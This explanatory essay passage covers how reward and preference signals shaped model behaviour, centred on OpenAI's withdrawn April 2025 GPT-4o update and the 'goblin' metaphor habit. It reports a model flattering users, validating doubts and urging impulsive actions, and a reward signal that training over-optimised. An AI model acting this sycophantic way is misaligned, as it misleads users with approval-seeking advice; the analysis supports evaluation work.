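The researchers treat the higher win rate as a sign of fitting to Arena, because the models did no better on MMLU. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. A more favourable interpretation is that training on real requests may teach a model to handle them better, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU would not detect. Comparing the accuracy of the three copies' answers to Arena prompts would help to separate better answers from more appealing ones.

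### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These faults went beyond style, because a response that endorses a bad decision makes a different claim from one that questions it.

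OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, including to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

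An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for 30% of the total, the frank response scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 40%, the flattering response scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour before the release:

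- **Automatic tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with users.** A small number of people tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

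The trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI evaluates such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is sound. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy one flattering reply but come to distrust a model that flatters them every day.

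OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". The testers were right in this case, but we can't tell from the account how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If such doubts are common, stopping every release that raises them would also block many good updates.

OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce even small updates and list their known limitations. By August, when it made GPT-5 warmer after the protests over GPT-4o's removal, OpenAI was reporting sycophancy test results.

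### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

The first clue was that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

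OpenAI then compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words. The signal rewarded playful metaphors, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model learned to mention goblins more often.

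The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. It found many examples containing these creatures in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused.

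There is strong evidence that the reward signal favoured these words, because OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks. The evidence that their use spread from Nerdy to other responses is less direct, since something else in the training could have made the words more common in both. Repeating the training without that reward signal would be a clearer test.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction barred Codex from mentioning these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

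OpenAI attributed the unintended habit to a reward signal it had designed to produce a particular personality, not to user votes. Replacing votes with rewards for chosen traits can therefore also lead to over-optimisation.

### Looking for changes in style before a release

Correctness benchmarks largely miss these faults, and preference signals may reward them. Thumbs-up ratings probably rewarded GPT-4o's flattery, so a developer could have checked both accuracy and user approval and still released the update.

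A more direct check is to give the old and new versions the same prompts and measure how their traits differ, as *Feedback Forensics* did with Maverick. An observant person can help find a habit as unexpected as the goblins. A safety researcher at OpenAI had come across a few goblins and gremlins, and asked for the words to be included in a search for verbal tics.

When developers find a change that wins votes, they still have to decide whether it is good for users. A short trial can show whether people like longer or warmer responses at first, but not whether they will still like them months later or whether the advice serves them well. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better guide than a single thumbs-up, but it takes longer to measure, and satisfied users may still have received bad advice.
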